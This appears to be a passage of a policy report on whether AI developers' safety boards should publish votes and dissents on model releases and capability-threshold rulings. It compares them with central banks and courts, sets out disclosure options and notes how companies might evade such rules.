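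SB 53 makes it risky for a developer to misrepresent an internal disagreement. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that described a contested decision as unanimous might break this rule, but one that published only the decision probably would not. The law also protects certain safety staff who tell California's attorney general, or people with authority inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger. Some dissenters on a safety board would qualify, but a member who merely thought a release was unwise might not.

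New York's amended RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles the California law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours. It does not require them to disclose how safety board members voted.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering disagreement. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report must justify accepting those risks and describe how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders had any input. An honest description of a 4 to 3 decision would arguably mention the split, though the code does not explicitly require this. The public may see only a summary of the report.

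The code also treats the freedom to challenge decisions about risk as a sign of a healthy culture. This encourages internal disagreement but doesn't require companies to publish it. A regulator could go further without a new public disclosure rule by asking developers to include vote counts and separate opinions in the confidential reports they already send.

### Few direct proposals

Proposals for AI safety boards to publish dissents appear to be very rare. Most suggestions concern outside reviewers, whistleblowers or the evidence behind a decision. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, for example, proposes ways for developers to share evidence about internal incidents, the control of AI agents and the pace of automated research. Better evidence would help outsiders judge a decision, but they still would not know whether the people who made it had agreed.

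In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies asked for a culture of open criticism in which staff could raise concerns with directors, regulators and the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Each employee would have decided whether to speak. A rule requiring a board to publish every dissent would take that choice away from board members. It might protect dissenters from accusations of disloyalty, but it would also expose those who preferred to object in private.

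Research on AI board design has mostly dealt with other questions. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, a 2023 paper by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers what such a board should be responsible for, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether those decisions should bind the company. Developers have not yet settled some of these questions for their own safety boards.

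## Applying the evidence to releases, advisory groups and threshold rulings

No leading AI developer appears to publish its safety board's votes, so evidence about publishing them has to come from other institutions. The more closely those institutions resemble a safety board, the more of the evidence applies.

### How safety boards differ from central banks and courts

The table compares one central bank committee and one court with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

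| | Bank of England's MPC | US Supreme Court | SAG | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Mostly the government | President and Senate | The chief executive or a designate | The existing trustees |
| Term | Three years or more | Life | One year, renewable | One year |
| Do mistakes become visible? | Often, within a year or two | Rarely | Sometimes for threshold rulings, rarely for releases | Rarely |
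| Regular workload | Eight rate decisions a year | About 60 cases a year | Every major new model | A risk report every three to six months |
| Evidence | Mostly public | Mostly public | Mostly secret | Mostly secret |
| Members' stake in the company | None | None | A salary and probably shares | No shares |

SAG members, who are employees of an AI developer, have the least job security of the four groups. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve became more guarded when they expected outsiders to read their words, even though nobody could easily fire them. This conformity effect should carry over to SAG members and may be larger.

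The discipline effect is less certain to carry over. Chinese independent directors who dissented later gained seats at other companies, and AI researchers who are right about a danger might also impress other employers. But an employee who has to leave may lose unvested shares.

Anthropic's trustees depend on each other for their seats. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a description from just before the company's stock market listing. A trustee who dissents has little to fear from the chief executive but might annoy the people who vote on that trustee's next term. Pressure from colleagues can be strong even when jobs are secure, since US appeals judges rarely dissent despite having life tenure.

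Readers sometimes learn who was right about a threshold ruling. In August 2026 OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it ruled in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had. A member who had predicted this in August would have been shown to be right within weeks. Later evidence rarely shows who was right about a release decision, so members deciding on releases are more likely to present the united front that Visser and Swank predict.

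Central bankers also vote often enough to build a record. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later. The later card separately assesses three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement), so at that pace the SAG would make about 15 such rulings a year. If later tests settled all 15, a member who only guessed would have a 6% chance of getting at least 11 right, while one who was right 70% of the time would have only a 52% chance. Readers would therefore need several years of named votes to identify the better judges, but members serve one year at a time.

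Secret evidence weakens the case for publishing board members' reasons more than the case for publishing vote counts. Anyone can check a central banker's argument against official inflation figures, but a reader of a safety board's dissent might learn why a member objected without being able to check whether the objection was sound. The vote count may matter more than it does at a central bank, because it sums up evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

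OpenAI has begun to give a few outside organisations more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception. But MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

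Judges and central bankers don't own shares in what they judge. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a dissent that moved the share price by 1% would change the company's value by $10 billion, which could put heavy pressure on the dissenter.

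Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), so ordinary shareholders would have little power to punish a dissenter directly. The pressure would come mainly from colleagues whose wealth depends on the share price. Keeping a vote secret would not solve the problem, because members and executives who knew of a split that mattered to investors might have to stop trading until the company disclosed it.

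In the Bologna experiment, attaching members' names to their votes improved decisions when members had a large private stake, but the experimenters paid participants for being right. The finding probably applies to board members who answer to someone outside the company, and much less to those whose colleagues reward loyalty.

### Threshold determinations

A vote count can badly misrepresent how close a threshold ruling was, because the count depends on the standard of proof. Suppose seven members put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. If the board asks whether the model has *probably* crossed, the vote is 7 to 0 for "not crossed". If it asks whether members can *rule out* a crossing, and they all think any chance above 10% is too high to do so, the same estimates produce a 7 to 0 vote for treating the threshold as crossed.

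OpenAI faces this problem in practice, because it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. The board should publish the exact question with the vote count. If it also published the median estimate (30%) and the range (15% to 45%), readers would see that the ruling was uncertain however the board had phrased the question.

Thresholds with several conditions, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, cause another difficulty. Suppose seven members considered the three conditions like this:

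| Members | Has progress doubled? | Does automation explain enough of it? | Will it accelerate further? | Are all three true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Vote** | **5–2** | **5–2** | **5–2** | **1–6** |

A large majority accepts each condition, but only one member thinks the model meets all of them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the board voted only on the overall question, it would report a 6 to 1 ruling that the threshold had not been crossed, and readers would not know that a large majority had accepted each condition. Voting on each condition and combining the results would produce the opposite ruling. The board therefore needs to choose its method before voting and publish the count for each condition.

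Minority votes may also help readers predict the next ruling, as they did on the Bank of England's committee. Interest rates go both up and down, but AI models mostly become more capable, so if three of seven members already think a model has crossed a threshold, they could well be in the majority a model or two later. Regulators and customers could use this to prepare. Votes from a minority that thinks the model has not crossed the threshold would tell readers less about future rulings.

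Publishing members' reasons anonymously would show what might change the result. For example, the minority might write that the model helps novices plan an attack but that nobody has tested whether they could complete the laboratory work. Members on each side could write a joint statement, which would make it harder to trace an argument to one person.

For threshold rulings, a board could give outsiders most of what they need to judge how close the decision was by publishing the vote count, estimates and joint reasons. Members' names would add less at first, because readers would not yet know whose judgment to trust. The board could release the names later, once further testing had settled the question.

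### Advisory groups of employees

Publishing names would probably deter some employees from dissenting, even if the chief executive already knows how they voted, because colleagues, reporters, investors and future employers would find out too.

Being named could protect a dissenter too. If a company fired someone a month after publishing their dissent, outsiders would ask why, whereas it can fire an unknown objector without attracting much attention. But employees would have to trust this protection, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 makes that harder, whatever the real reasons for it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that leaving AI companies to regulate themselves is dangerous.

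Letting each member choose whether to be named would not work well in a small group. Members who agreed with leadership would have a strong incentive to sign. If three of seven signed in favour of a release and the published vote was 4 to 3 against, everyone would know that the other four had voted against it. An advisory group of employees should therefore publish either all the names or none, and the evidence on career concerns favours none.

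Disclosing that leadership overruled the group reveals a disagreement with the chief executive but not how any member voted, so it puts much less pressure on individuals than publishing votes would. It also lets outsiders ask for an explanation, as they could when the FDA approved aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation.

A case at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, shows the effect such a disclosure can have. In 2022 the company's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of Taser-armed drones. Weeks later, after a school shooting, Axon announced that it would develop the drones anyway. Board members made their vote public, Axon paused the project within days, and nine members resigned. Employees would find it harder to do the same than these board members, who were outsiders with other careers.

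A rule for the SAG would need a careful definition of "overruled", because instead of saying yes or no, the group can ask for more tests or recommend different conditions for a release. OpenAI says in its framework that the group will try to make such recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so most disagreements would probably be about conditions. If the SAG asks for a stronger filter and the chief executive releases the model with the old one, the company should have to disclose that, just as it would have to disclose an outright refusal to follow advice.

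Leadership might press the group to soften its advice so that there was nothing to disclose. It can already do that, and if a member gives way, the public is no worse informed than it is now. The group could partly guard against this pressure by recording its recommendation before it learns what the chief executive wants.

The SAG's minority could also influence what happens after a release. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. A member who doubts a safeguard could ask the company to add a condition, such as a certain number of successful attacks in a month. If OpenAI published the condition, outsiders would know what to watch for but not who had proposed it.

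### Release decisions by directors and trustees

Directors and trustees generally have other careers and more protection from the chief executive, so the argument for publishing their names is stronger. Its strength depends on whether they are as independent as they look and whether they actually make decisions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the formal power to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, under a 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Stokel-Walker reports. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the commercial company. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is only a nonvoting observer on the commercial board. Many of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar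 of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors might find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

Attributed votes, unlike an unattributed count, would let readers check this worry. If directors who sit on both boards usually voted for release and the others usually voted against, readers would have reason to suspect that commercial interests mattered.

At Anthropic, directors or trustees may rarely have a release vote to publish. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions. The scaling policy requires approval from both the board and the LTBT in only one exceptional case. The trust's main power is to choose and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the founders control the election of the other three.

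Publishing names would still be useful when the board does vote. Its chair, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so readers might reasonably count their agreement as less than two independent opinions.

The trustees' independence is limited. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a newer check. If the trust nominates one specially designated director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. This might protect the director from trustees who disliked how the director voted, but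 it would also give people with shares in the company a say in who keeps the seat.

Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, a trustee's signed vote would be better evidence of whether a release seemed prudent than of what a cybersecurity test showed. A short signed explanation would help readers tell which of these the trustee was judging.

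Despite these doubts, publishing how each outside director or trustee voted seems reasonable, provided that nobody can remove them or decline to reappoint them because of a vote. One-year terms don't protect them from this. A single longer term, like the twelve years that German constitutional judges serve, would protect them much better.

### One decision under six disclosure rules

Suppose a group of seven employees votes on whether to release a model before discussing it. They vote 4 to 3 against, but the chief executive releases it anyway because a rival has launched something similar. Two of the four objectors think attackers will get past the model's cybersecurity filter. A third wants another month of tests, and the fourth trusts the safeguards but thinks the benefits are too small.

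| Disclosure rule | What outsiders learn | How people inside might behave |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The company released the model. | Objectors avoid public blame, but the chief executive can ignore them at little cost. Someone may leak the vote. |
| Unattributed count | The group opposed the release by 4 to 3. | The chief executive has a reason to win over one objector before the vote. |
| Count with anonymous reasons | They also learn that the dispute was about the filter, testing and benefits. | Members argue more carefully but leave out details that would identify them. |
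| Attributed opinions | They also learn who objected, and can consider each member's interests. | Some employees give way. Others write to impress readers outside the company. |
| Full release after a year | They learn nothing at launch and everything later. | Members feel less immediate pressure and may expect later evidence to vindicate them. |
| Disclosure to a regulator or reviewer only | They learn at most that someone independent saw the vote. | Members can describe the filter's weakness frankly if they trust the reader to keep it secret. |

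Keeping the vote secret would badly mislead outsiders. Suppose each member is right 70% of the time, their votes are independent, and before the vote the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A reader who thinks the company follows its advisers will assume a majority voted for release and put the chance that the model is safe at 87%. A reader who knows the real vote will put it at 30%.

The chief executive might also prefer publishing the count to disclosing only that he or she had overruled the group. A reader who knew that a majority had objected, but not its size, would put the chance of safety at 13%, because most majorities on such a group are larger than 4 to 3. Learning that the vote was 4 to 3 would raise this to 30%. The chief executive may also know something that the group did not, and could publish it next to the vote as a reason for overruling the group.

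With a vote this close, a small conformity effect can reverse the result. Suppose publishing names gave each of the four objectors a 20% chance of switching sides, while the other three would not switch. The chance that all four would hold firm is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the other 59% of cases, the group would approve the release and there would be no overruling to disclose. If publishing an unattributed count reduced each objector's chance of switching to 5%, the majority against release would hold 81% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show how publishing names could give the public less information than publishing only the count.

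Publishing the vote count without names would still give the chief executive a reason to lobby the objector who seemed easiest to persuade, because one changed vote would turn a public embarrassment into an approval. Lobbying would be harder if members cast written ballots simultaneously, before leadership hears how the group is leaning. If lobbying happened anyway, publishing any later change in the count would expose it.

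A year's delay would be long compared with the life of a model. At its recent pace, OpenAI could publish about five more system cards in that time. The delay would protect members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group from the press and investors more than from leadership, and it might last longer than their terms.

The company could publish in stages, releasing the vote count at launch, the reasons about the filter after engineers had fixed it, and names only if later evidence settled who was right. OpenAI already asks outside assessors for a similar delay, so that it has time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay that ended only when the company declared a problem fixed could last forever, so the rule would need a deadline.

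Disclosure to a regulator or reviewer works best if they can act before the launch. An assessor who learns of the vote a month later can only criticise the decision. The SSC could stop the release, so sending it every overruled recommendation, with full reasons and a few days to respond, might do more for safety than publishing the count. It would do less for public trust, since people would have to believe that the directors had taken the objections seriously.

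### Dangerous details, small groups and strategic dissent

Some dissents would be dangerous to publish. Even a short statement that two members distrust the cybersecurity filter could help attackers decide where to concentrate. This is a good reason to delay or edit the dissenters' explanations, but a poor reason to hide the vote count, which contains no technical details. An SSC member could approve the edits. If engineers cannot fix a weakness, the details may have to stay secret.

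Members of small groups are harder to protect, since even a vote count without names may expose a well-known sceptic. A small group could instead publish combined figures for the year. If seven members made 15 rulings, it could report that 22 of the 105 votes were dissents. This would show whether the group ever disagreed and make individual votes hard to trace. Readers would not learn which models the group had split over, so this would be a fallback for groups whose members faced serious risks.

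Publication might also attract *strategic dissent*, in which members object to gain something for themselves. One member might vote against every release so as never to be blamed for a disaster. Another might threaten a public dissent to win a concession on an unrelated matter. Readers learn nothing from the vote of a member who always objects, but in an unattributed count they can't tell it from a sincere warning.

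Asking members for probabilities would make such a member easier to detect once the truth comes out. One common method penalizes each estimate by the square of its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the threshold was crossed and 0 if it was not. If one model in five turns out to have crossed the threshold, a member who always says 90% receives an average penalty of 0.65, and one who always says 20% receives 0.16. The group could keep these scores private and still use them when deciding whom to reappoint. The method would not help with most release decisions, where a written reason and a statement of what would change the member's mind are probably the best available checks.

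### How a company could evade the rule

The simplest way to avoid publishing dissents is to appoint people who will not dissent. OpenAI's leadership chooses every SAG member, so it could do this without breaking any rule. Outsiders might eventually notice too many unanimous votes. If seven members voted independently, before any discussion, and each was right 90% of the time, they would all agree in about 48% of cases, and the chance of ten unanimous votes in a row would be about 1 in 1,600. A better safeguard would be to let the SSC choose some of the members and to make the company announce every appointment and removal.

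Executives could also settle a release in private and ask the safety board to vote only on a minor detail, or leadership could decide without the board, as OpenAI's framework allows. They might also present a large change as a series of small ones. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, and the SAG settles unclear cases. A disclosure rule should therefore cover rulings that a model needs no review, and should require the company to say when it released a model without asking for advice.

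Reorganisations can have the same effect even when nobody intends to hide anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the leaders of this research all reported to its head of safety. Putting risk experts closer to the engineers could improve their work, but a rule that named the old team might no longer cover the people making the judgments. The rule should therefore apply to whoever recommends or makes the decision, whatever their title.

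The company could rewrite the rule as well. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had good reason to, because its models had outgrown a document that mostly dated from 2023. But a disclosure rule that existed only in that document could disappear in the revision. The rule would be harder to drop quietly if it were in an agreement with an attorney general, like the one that sets out the SSC's powers.

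Finally, a company could abolish votes. To guard against this, the rule could require each member to record a position and a probability on every covered decision, even without a formal vote. A company that refused would have to state that it had released the model without recording its advisers' views. Readers might then suspect that the advisers had disagreed, especially if rival companies were publishing unanimous votes.
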